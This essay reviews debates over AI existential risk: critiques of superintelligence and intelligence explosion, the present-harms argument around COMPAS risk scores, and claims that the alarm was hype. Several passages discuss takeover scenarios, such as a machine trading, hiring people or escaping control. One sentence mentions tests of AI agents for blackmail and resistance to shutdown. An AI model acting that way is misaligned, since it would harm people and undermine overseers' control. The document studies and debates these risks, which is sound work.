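Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, attacked the idea of superintelligence itself in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his site, The Technium. He reported that audiences at his talks most often asked him whether AI would take all the jobs and drive humans extinct, and he traced this fear partly to people such as Hawking, Musk and Gates. The warnings were apparently famous enough to reach him through his audiences.

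Kelly argued that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities that can't be measured on a single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from dimmest to brightest. A squirrel remembers where it has hidden thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He added an engineer's rule that a design cannot be best at everything, so a general-purpose mind will always be worse than a specialized one at the specialist's task. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expected AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things but none better at everything.

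Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. That would be "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive only because humans allow it. To be dangerous, a machine would only have to beat people at the few things that decide who is in control, such as planning, persuasion and making technology. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* also found Kelly's arguments unconvincing.

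Kelly expected a general-purpose AI to be worse than specialized ones, like a Swiss army knife that is passable at many jobs and excellent at none. That prediction has not held up well. A single language model can now translate, write software and explain a photograph, often better than programs designed for one of those jobs. But he was right that machine abilities would be uneven and alien. AI is much better at programming than at robotics, for example.

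He also observed that nothing physical is infinite and asked of intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Even if intelligence has a limit, it need not be close to the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and its size is constrained by the birth canal, while a data center has neither restriction.

Kelly was most persuasive about what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He wrote that no mind could cure cancer just by reading the existing literature, because somebody has to run experiments, and processes in cells take time. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins, quickly doing what would have taken laboratories centuries, but it relied on experiments too, having learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already worked out. The need for experiments would slow a superintelligence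 trying to develop new medicines or weapons, but it would be little protection against one that broke into computers.

### Could AI set off an intelligence explosion?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the widely used programming tool Keras, published the most detailed attack on the intelligence explosion on 27 November 2017. On his own site Chollet lists the essay as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, although its first critics knew it as *The impossibility*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, quoted much of it and replied line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The main steps were these:

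1. Intelligence is always specialized for particular problems and surroundings, so no mind can become arbitrarily intelligent just by improving its brain.
2. Exceptionally intelligent people do not gain exceptional power, so a superhuman brain would not either.
3. Civilization as a whole designs AI, with its books, computers and institutions, and individual brains are not what limits progress.
4. Civilization has been improving itself for a long time, and because of bottlenecks its progress is roughly linear.
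5. Therefore an AI that helps to improve AI will not set off an explosion.

For the first step Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most possible problems are pure noise, and we do not live in a world of noise. He explained this with a rule for predicting coin flips that dates from the 18th century. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives this probability of heads on the next flip:

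(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance of another head. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 2/3. A rule that always gives 73 percent is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for nearly every other coin. The first rule predicts that coin about as well after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works on coins with other biases. A person is more general still. If heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, a person notices the pattern, while the first rule only estimates that a third of the flips are heads. None of these methods works on every sequence, but some work in many more of the situations that actually occur. The theorem is therefore compatible with a machine that is more general than people.

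On the second step, Yudkowsky quoted Scott Aaronson's reaction, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" But he relied more on the observation that all human brains are nearly alike. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean humans can't. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that started without any human games and surpassed centuries of human play after three days of playing against itself. This shows that human talent does not set the limit in Go, but it is weaker evidence about science, where a program cannot play millions of quick games with a clear winner.

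Chollet's third step was his most original, and Yudkowsky's answers to it are uneven. He mentioned a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that human brains combine badly. This is weak evidence, because chess doesn't depend on laboratories or supply chains. Yudkowsky's better answer was a thought experiment in which AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers. He thought progress might speed up by a factor of 50, since experiments would still take time. That figure is a guess, but Chollet's claim implies that the speed-up would be close to zero, which is hard to believe.

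They disagreed most about the record of progress. Chollet wrote that no complex system in the real world follows the equation

*X*(*t* + 1) = *X*(*t*) × *a*, with *a* greater than 1

in which each period's growth is proportional to what is already there. Yudkowsky called this "refuted by a single glance at world GDP". If an economy grows 3 percent a year, *a* is 1.03 and output doubles about every 23 years. World output has grown in roughly this way for a long time, so Chollet's general claim is false. His narrower claim about science is more plausible. He thought physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous half century, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history. Yudkowsky put it down to human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", but he did not show that a machine would avoid the slowdown. It may simply be that the easier discoveries come first.

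The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), took a position between them. He liked parts of Chollet's essay and saw no use in imagining computers as a new species. But he thought science had been accelerating, because scientists use discoveries to build tools that lead to more discoveries. He also thought a large simulated population of even average people would speed it up if they thought fast enough. He wrote that he was "with the alarmists" in worrying about powerful technology whose behavior nobody can fully predict.

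In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Chollet was claiming that recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, rises about as fast as the effort to overcome it. Kelly had found support for this from an unlikely source, Ray Kurzweil. When Kelly asked him for evidence of exponential progress in AI, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing power and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. If that continues after machines take over the research, an AI that improves AI could produce steady progress instead of an explosion. Yudkowsky said at the outset that he was testing Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an explosion would happen. Neither world output nor the history of physics can settle whether one would, because people did the research in both cases.

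## Did present harms matter more?

Someone can accept that superintelligence is possible and still think society should concentrate on the harm AI is doing now. Jaron Lanier hinted at this view in 2000, and in 2009 some members of the AAAI panel wanted to focus on "shorter-term challenges". In 2016, skeptics began using the argument to answer Musk and Bostrom directly.

The present-harms argument usually combines two claims. The first is that the harms AI already causes matter more than a speculative catastrophe. Whether that is right depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. The second is that talk of catastrophe takes attention or money away from present harms. This is a factual claim, and the best available test found no consistent sign of such an effect in public opinion. Nobody has properly tested whether it occurs in funding or lawmaking.

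### Crawford, Calo and Domingos

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article from June 2016. She began with the warnings of "luminaries like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom", which she said had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the sexism, racism and other discrimination in software that was already sorting people into categories. She closed by writing that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias, while the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator".

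That October she made a broader case in the journal Nature with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Crawford and Calo (2016) pointed out that doctors, banks, employers and courts already relied on AI systems, but that no agreed methods existed for assessing the systems' lasting effects on people. They cited a 2013 study which found that Google searches for first names common among black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches than searches for names associated with white people. They also cited a study of software in Chicago that was meant to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. The study found that the software made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on this kind of research.

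They opened one part of their case by quoting the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. In a 2015 book, he wrote that people fear computers will become too clever, when in fact "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". The joke describes the Chicago software well, but it is no argument against Bostrom, because the harm crude programs can do today doesn't rule out a different kind of harm from capable ones later.

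Crawford's evidence that software could discriminate did not depend on Musk. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had published a framework for evaluating biased computer systems in 1996, and her gravest example came from a news investigation published a month before her article. The celebrities gave her something to contrast these harms with, since few people could have called fear of superintelligence a distraction when hardly anyone had heard of it. Baum (2018) gives a similar account in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He attributes the surge of attention mainly to Bostrom's book, the celebrities' comments and the activists who worked alongside them, and treats Crawford's article as representative of the backlash.

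Calo answered Musk and Hawking by name in a law review article, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). He was more careful there than he and Crawford had been in Nature. He wrote that too much attention to an AI apocalypse "has the potential to distract policymakers" and could discourage investment in research on AI's present effects, though he allowed that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some thought. He was blunter in a press interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*. He said it was "interesting" to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when someone had died in a self-driving car Musk had built. In a later essay, Calo dropped the qualification and wrote that prioritizing the risk of annihilation "distracts" from dealing with AI's harms.

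Andrew Ng suggested that hype about evil AI was worse than a distraction from job losses. According to Lynch, he said it served to "whitewash" the problem, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it. But several of the people who warned about AI had raised the subject of jobs themselves. Gates did so in the same Reddit answer that expressed his concern about superintelligence, and the research paper attached to the January 2015 open letter included jobs among its topics.

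### The dispute over risk scores

Crawford's gravest example was COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in several US states saw its scores when they decided on bail or sentences. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime, the program had rated 45 percent of black people and 23 percent of white people as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. Crawford wrote in the New York Times that judges could do little to understand such scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret.

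The company, Northpointe, replied that its scores were fair because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right. The invented example below has two groups of 300 people, and the label "high risk" is equally accurate for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 200 | 100 |
| Rearrested among those labeled high risk | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
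| Labeled low risk | 100 | 200 |
| Rearrested among those labeled low risk | 30 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Not rearrested, whatever the label | 150 | 180 |
| Wrongly labeled high risk among those not rearrested | 80 (53%) | 40 (22%) |

A judge who sees the label learns the same thing about a defendant from either group. But a person in group A who is not rearrested is more than twice as likely to get the wrong label. This happens because half of group A is rearrested, compared with only 40 percent of group B. Computer scientists soon proved that when these rates differ, no imperfect score can be fair in both ways. The rates may themselves reflect bias, since arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

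The case supports Crawford because the software affected people's freedom and the public could not inspect it. It also shows that a present harm can be hard to define. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what a fair score would be, and more data could not settle the disagreement.

### Does a certain harm outweigh a possible catastrophe?

Calo acknowledged that if AI were going to end humanity, work on any other AI policy might amount to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". To avoid this conclusion, he had to argue that the danger was very small. Most of his reasons came from other skeptics: no known research pointed the way to general machine intelligence, a machine would have no desire for power, and the warnings came almost exclusively from people who had not worked in the field. The claim that present harms matter more therefore depends in large part on the expertise objection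 and the too-far-off argument, and it weakens if they do.

Calo added his own objection, that Bostrom's paperclip machine was unlikely to be so primitive that it pursued a single arbitrary goal "and yet so advanced" that it could outwit all of humanity. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a direct answer, because skill at reaching a goal does not include a tendency to question it. But the thesis is only that such a machine is possible, while Calo's objection was about how likely it is.

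Even with a precise probability of extinction, a foundation would still need to know what its next grant could achieve before deciding how to spend it. In 2016 a researcher could test the scores a court was using, but could not test a superintelligence because none existed. But very few people were working on the long-term problem, so one more might have made a large difference. The 2015 research paper's comparison with fire insurance applies here too. A homeowner with a leaking roof has good reason both to repair it and to buy fire insurance, as long as the insurance is cheap.

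Crawford's remark about affluent white men is a fair criticism of whose worries get a hearing, but it isn't evidence about the danger, and human extinction would kill the poor as well as the rich. Baum noticed an irony in the belief that everyone counts equally. It is a reason to oppose racial bias, but some philosophers extend it to the huge number of people who might live in the future, which makes today's bias look minor by comparison. Baum admitted that this way of setting priorities "can seem harsh". A reader who rejects it can still care about extinction for the sake of people alive now.

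### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about other harms?

The warnings could have crowded out concern about present harms only if the two competed for something limited, such as the public's worry, researchers' time, grant money or space on a legislature's agenda. The warnings would also have to have caused the shift away from present harms. Crawford and Calo did not show in 2016 that any of this had happened.

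Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, traced the worry about distraction to Crawford and Calo and tested it on public opinion. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from February to June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

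The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, rather than distracting them from those harms.

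The second experiment gave one sign of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After statistical adjustment, the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi looked for the effect again in the larger third experiment and found a tiny change in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. They concluded that they had no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than the flat claim in their title that there is none.

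These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they do not show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. By 2024 they had probably heard a lot about AI's everyday faults, unlike most readers when Hawking spoke to the BBC. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether warnings draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

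### Did the warnings divert money, research or laws?

The most detailed analysis of the distraction claim is philosophical. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it mainly from articles of 2023 and 2024, when the argument had returned in a form more hostile to technology companies. Their version runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to focus on laws about future AI.
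2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues considered whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, had grown nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction, and noted that some of the money could go toward fixing present harms. Technology executives had great influence over policy, but they would have had it anyway. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries had typically played risks down. As for politicians, California's governor had signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

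Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction claim "largely unsupported", but granted that the two concerns sometimes compete. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless against a machine that escapes control. They also accepted that companies could distract people by talking abstractly about future systems while playing down current harms.

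Their analysis shows that critics had asserted more than they could prove, but its few examples cannot rule out that some distraction occurred. A legislature that passes a law on deepfakes may still have spent less time on discrimination than it otherwise would have. Risto Uuk, a co-author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on existential risk since 2014. That is a reason to check the examples, but the main point about missing evidence holds regardless of who makes it.

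Musk's $10 million gift is the clearest case of money in the celebrity years. It would count as a diversion only if he, or the researchers who received it, would otherwise have worked on present harms. Musk gave it because he was worried about existential risk, so it was probably new money for AI safety. Legislators' attention also seems not to have been fixed yet, since Calo himself found no congressional hearings on AI before 2016 and only two that year. With attention to AI growing from almost nothing, interest in one part of the subject could grow without reducing interest in another.

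Counts of research papers roughly indicate how researchers divide their time. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and the rest as mixed. Safety research had therefore not driven ethics out of these conferences, but nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without it. The totals also depend on the choice of conferences, some of which were devoted to ethics. The "safety" category includes work on ordinary reliability, so it is much broader than research motivated by fear of extinction.

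### Proposals to reconcile the two camps

Roytburg and Miller also found that the camps rarely work together. About 83 percent of the collaborations they measured were between people in the same category. The division may be less sharp than that, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, had tried early on to end the quarrel. A week before Crawford and Calo's comment appeared, Baum (2016) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some actions could address both near-term and long-term threats. In his 2018 paper, he called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that the more important division was between people who cared about AI's effects on society and people who were mainly interested in AI itself. Each side included both kinds of people,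 and Baum wanted the presentists and futurists who cared about society to work together. He proposed three joint projects: making concern for society normal among AI researchers, doing technical research that makes any AI safer, and building up government expertise that would still be useful as AI changed.

An example from Crawford and Calo shows how technical work on present harms and on future risks can overlap. Researchers had trained a program to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they were rarely recorded as having needed further care, and the program learned accurately from these misleading records. A tool that exposes this kind of mistake would be useful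 to someone auditing a court's software and to someone worried about a superintelligence with a flawed goal.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a similar case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that people concerned about the long term should care about current research and policy because these could shape what happens later, and that people concerned about the present could benefit from the other camp's work on forecasting and contingency planning. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse. It does not estimate how likely this is, leaving that to future research.

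People in Crawford's position have reason to be wary of some of these offers. Baum recommended emphasizing near-term problems partly because they are easier to "sell", and he hoped that some of the people they attracted would later come to care about the long term. If discrimination matters because it draws people to another cause, or because it might contribute to extinction, the harm to the defendant in a Florida court is secondary, yet someone can think that harm important enough on its own.

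Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) had a different objection. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, they argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are ambiguous and do not describe researchers' real differences well. For example, the signatories of the July 2015 open letter expected autonomous weapons within years, which makes the weapons a near-term concern, but they also feared a global arms race. A researcher might also study a current system because its effects could last for generations.

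Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, propose the more limited goal of finding shared problems, such as making AI systems more transparent, without necessarily trying to merge the two communities or their values. They write that a merger may be infeasible, and that it may also be undesirable, since separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would dilute. They had a language model score 3,536 papers from both fields on how they dealt with the other side. It placed 95.4 percent under "disengagement" and only 32 papers under "radical confrontation". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the dispute, which seems too strong for many of these papers. A study of errors in face recognition may not mention superintelligence because the topic isn't relevant. Still, open hostility was rare in the research, even if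 it was common in newspapers.

Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the gap* (2021), suggested that the camps could cooperate on policy without settling their disagreement. They borrowed a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Both camps might want independent audits of AI systems, for example, one to find discrimination and the other to find dangerous abilities. Such an agreement works only while both camps want the same measure. If a regulator can afford to audit only the hiring software that thousands of employers use or the few most powerful models, somebody has to decide which to audit first.

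## Was the alarm hype, and did it do damage of its own?

Crawford and Calo objected that the warnings drew attention away from other concerns. Some other critics called the alarm a myth or an exaggeration, and others argued that alarm does damage of its own by discouraging research, investment or the use of AI.

Most versions of the hype argument explain why people might believe the warnings, which is only weak evidence that the warnings are false. The argument that the warnings hurt innovation is easier to test. If it were right, funding for AI should have fallen, but it rose in those years.

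### A myth that hides the workers

In his Edge talk of November 2014, Lanier said AI was probably a bigger threat "as a fake thing" than it would be if it were real. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition work, and he liked AI techniques but disliked the quasi-religious mythology around them.

Lanier's comparison with religion was partly about money. He argued that people have often worked for a god and in practice enriched its priests, and he saw the same arrangement in translation software. For three decades, researchers had failed to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got software to translate by matching phrases against an enormous collection of human translations. Slang and news change every day, so the software constantly needs new examples, which companies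 gather from millions of translators without paying or telling them. Translators earn less as a result, although the software still depends on them. Lanier said that anyone who thinks of the software as an independent mind overlooks the translators' work.

This complaint still applies, and authors and artists have since made it about chatbots and image generators. But companies could pay every translator fairly without making a superintelligence any safer. The complaint is relevant to the danger only in one respect, which is that if AI always needs people to supply examples, it is not as independent as the warnings assumed. Carnegie Endowment (2023) made a related point, crediting much-hyped AI discoveries to the scientists who had recast old problems in a form that AI could handle. Yet a machine that has learned from people does not need their help to act on what it learned. AlphaGo Zero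 learned without human games, and AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

Lanier also proposed controlling killer drones and no longer worrying about the software that directs them. This is only partly reassuring, because a program can do a great deal of harm without special hardware, through the ordinary computers that banks and hospitals already use.

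### An idea attractive to clever people

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave one of the funniest and most thorough versions of the hype argument in *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, an October 2016 talk in Zagreb. He said he had to take the subject seriously because so many others did, including Hawking and Musk. He then separated "inside" arguments, about whether the warnings were correct, from "outside" arguments, about the people who believed them. Many of his inside arguments were short analogies, which MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered one by one.

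| Cegłowski's argument | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|
| Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier, so a machine without a body might fail to control people | A program with an internet connection can trade stocks, rent computers and hire people, who respond to words much better than cats do |
| Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s | The cleverer side improves with practice, as people did when they went from clubbing rats to using traps, poison and birth control |
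| Nobody can become a great brain surgeon by operating on their own brain | A program can install a better version of itself or write a successor |
| Children need years of experience to become intelligent | A program could learn from a year of British health service records, equal to about 50,000 years of one doctor's practice |
| A brilliant roommate did nothing but smoke and play video games | Companies have little reason to build lazy machines, and somebody has to work out how to give a machine limited ambitions |

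MIRI showed that Cegłowski's examples of cats and emus prove little about superintelligence, but some of its replies were too hasty. A doctor learns partly by trying things, while records show only what other people tried. The program that would have sent asthma patients home made that mistake even though it had learned from plenty of records. Cegłowski's argument about childhood was therefore a good reason to expect some delay, though not necessarily the decades he suggested.

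He asked how people who "can't even build a secure webcam" could give a superintelligence a reliable moral code. If they can't, that supports the other side's case for worry, since companies might build the machine anyway. MIRI agreed that nobody should try to solve ethics in one attempt, and recommended research on machines that pursue limited tasks and tolerate their makers' mistakes.

For the outside argument, Cegłowski imagined strangers in robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO will land in two years. He argued that you should suspect a cult even if you can't refute them after an hour. He thought belief in superintelligence looked much the same, with an all-powerful being, urgency, appeals for money and, by his count, four routes to immortality. He called it "Religion 2.0". In his view, clever people were especially vulnerable because they trust long chains of reasoning that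 lead to absurd conclusions.

MIRI granted that appearances are evidence, but only up to a point. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much they should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a religious look if the warning is true ÷ chance of a religious look if it is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the warning a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that false warnings of this kind always attract believers who sound religious, while true ones do so half the time. The odds then fall to 1 to 18, or about 5 percent, but few people would ignore a 5 percent chance of extinction. The reduction may also be too large, because people giving a true warning about the end of the world would also sound urgent and ask for money. MIRI's own example was the Wright brothers. Many others had wrongly believed they could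 fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost.

The outside view is most useful to people who cannot judge the reasoning for themselves. Cegłowski counted himself among them, recalling that late-night radio had once convinced him a UFO was about to abduct him. But such people should also consider that some of those who take the warning seriously do not seem like cranks. MIRI listed ten AI researchers who did, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

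Cegłowski's opening story also shows the limits of his method. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. They settled the question by calculating how the nitrogen in the air would react, not by asking why the idea appealed to physicists. Cegłowski argued that they could trust the answer because they understood the physics, whereas AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". This was largely true in 2016, but much less so by June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* quoted part of the remark. By then, researchers had tested AI agents for blackmail and resistance to shutdown, though nobody could test a superintelligence.

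### Silicon Valley's picture of itself

Near the end of his talk, Cegłowski compared believers to children in a tent who are scared of their own shadows. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang developed a similar idea in his December 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang (2017) began with Musk's speech to the governors that July, then discussed an example Musk had given to Vanity Fair, in which an AI told to pick strawberries ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that the scenario sounds absurd to most people, but that technology companies already behave that way, growing as fast as they can and destroying their competitors. He argued that billionaires such as Gates and Musk expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing "because that's the attitude they adopted".

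Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine. A false alarm would have been a useful distraction for Facebook, he thought, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang took the fears as evidence about the people who held them.

Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance cannot refute a prediction. For example, the fact that fusion power plants resemble stars does not mean nobody will ever build one. Alexander also noted that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he believed was living in Chicago at the time, and that Hawking had endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. If so, the psychology of Silicon Valley cannot explain where the idea came from, though it might explain why rich technologists liked it. Some of Alexander's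 readers thought he had missed the point because Chiang was mainly warning about capitalism, in which case Chiang and Bostrom can both be right.

Chiang did give two reasons to doubt the danger itself. He wrote that a superintelligence might just as well be a mathematician that does nothing but prove theorems. Bostrom's pi machine is almost exactly that, and it would still be dangerous. Chiang also thought that a truly intelligent machine would stop to ask whether its course of action was a good idea. His own example of corporations counts against this. The people who run them can ask that question, but by his account they chase market share anyway because nothing rewards them for stopping.

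### Blaming the journalists

Erik Sofge blamed the alarm on bad reporting. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (Popular Science, 2015), he attacked CNET and BBC News for running frightening headlines about that January's research letter. Neither outlet had quoted anyone who helped write it, and both had filled out their stories with Musk and Hawking. Bart Selman, who contributed to the letter, told Sofge that it was meant partly to calm people down, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence.

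Sofge was right about the letter, but he had to update his article after Musk announced his gift for safety research, conceding that he had "underplayed" the institute's interest in acting on the subject. The press was also less uniformly gloomy than Sofge implied. Fast and Horvitz found that coverage in the New York Times was mostly optimistic.

Bostrom could still be right even if a headline was misleading. Selman gave a better reason for doubt when he told Sofge that unlimited computing resources need not produce exponential gains, since larger problems can involve many more variables. Chollet later defended a similar claim at length. Selman also suspected "fundamental barriers" and thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, though computers have since become very good at both programming and mathematics.

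### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, did most to promote the innovation argument. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* describes a debate it held in June 2015. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, agreed at the debate that researchers should already be working on safety, but warned that too much talk of "doomsday scenarios" could dry up funding and create a backlash. The other panelists included Stuart Russell and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. Their estimates of when superhuman AI might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years.

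By December, ITIF's tone was harsher, and it nominated ten candidates for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early 19th century. The nominees included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on killer robots, opponents of genetically modified food and states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF (2015) wrote that such people no longer used sledgehammers but had "something much more powerful: bad ideas". In a passage quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Atkinson said that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away and that this "should not be debatable". He feared that money would soon be available only for controlling AI, not for building it.

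The alarmists won in January 2016 with 27 percent of a public vote, though ITIF's announcement did not include the number of voters. In the announcement, Atkinson said that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, but that Musk's remark about summoning the demon "takes us two steps back". ITIF had named both men in December as examples of the alarmists it meant, although Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported that it had not directly named either as a nominee.

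Russell and Tegmark had already objected on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), writing that if Musk, Gates and Alan Turing were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". They wanted AI research to continue and thought safety work would help. They also pointed out that biology and chemistry had flourished after governments banned biological and chemical weapons.

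*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, in ACM Ubiquity, also criticized the prize, comparing it to the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire mocked wasteful public spending from 1975 to 1988. Proxmire often targeted research projects, and Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, thought the fear of ridicule had made people avoid risks. ITIF was therefore defending innovation with a method that may have harmed it. The article added that a few technology companies provided most of ITIF's money, that the original Luddites did not oppose all innovation, and that the machines they broke did threaten their jobs.

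These are good objections to the prize, but Atkinson's economic argument doesn't depend on its name. In a report the following June, ITIF (2016) wrote that AI systems were "no different than shovels or tractors" and that developing them more slowly would slow income growth and progress in health care. It also dismissed the idea that AI would enable bias and abuse as a myth. That same month, Kate Crawford argued in the New York Times that bias was the real danger. She and Atkinson agreed that Musk was distracting people, but they disagreed about what he was distracting them from.

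### Did the warnings cost AI any money?

Atkinson's fear had some basis, since public alarm had helped to slow nuclear power. AI researchers also worried about alarm. Yoshua Bengio said in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015) that "fear-mongering" might turn away investors and students, and that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers.

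Investors do not seem to have been frightened. The same article reported that as many as 170 startups were working on AI, that Facebook had opened a research lab and that Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind. Russell and Tegmark wrote at the end of 2015 that AI had received more investment than ever since the debate intensified, citing mainly the $1 billion promised to OpenAI, a new research organization co-founded by Musk. Donors eventually paid only a small part of that sum, but the example is still awkward for ITIF. Musk was funding AI research because he was worried about AI, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT, so his alarm may well have made the technology advance faster.

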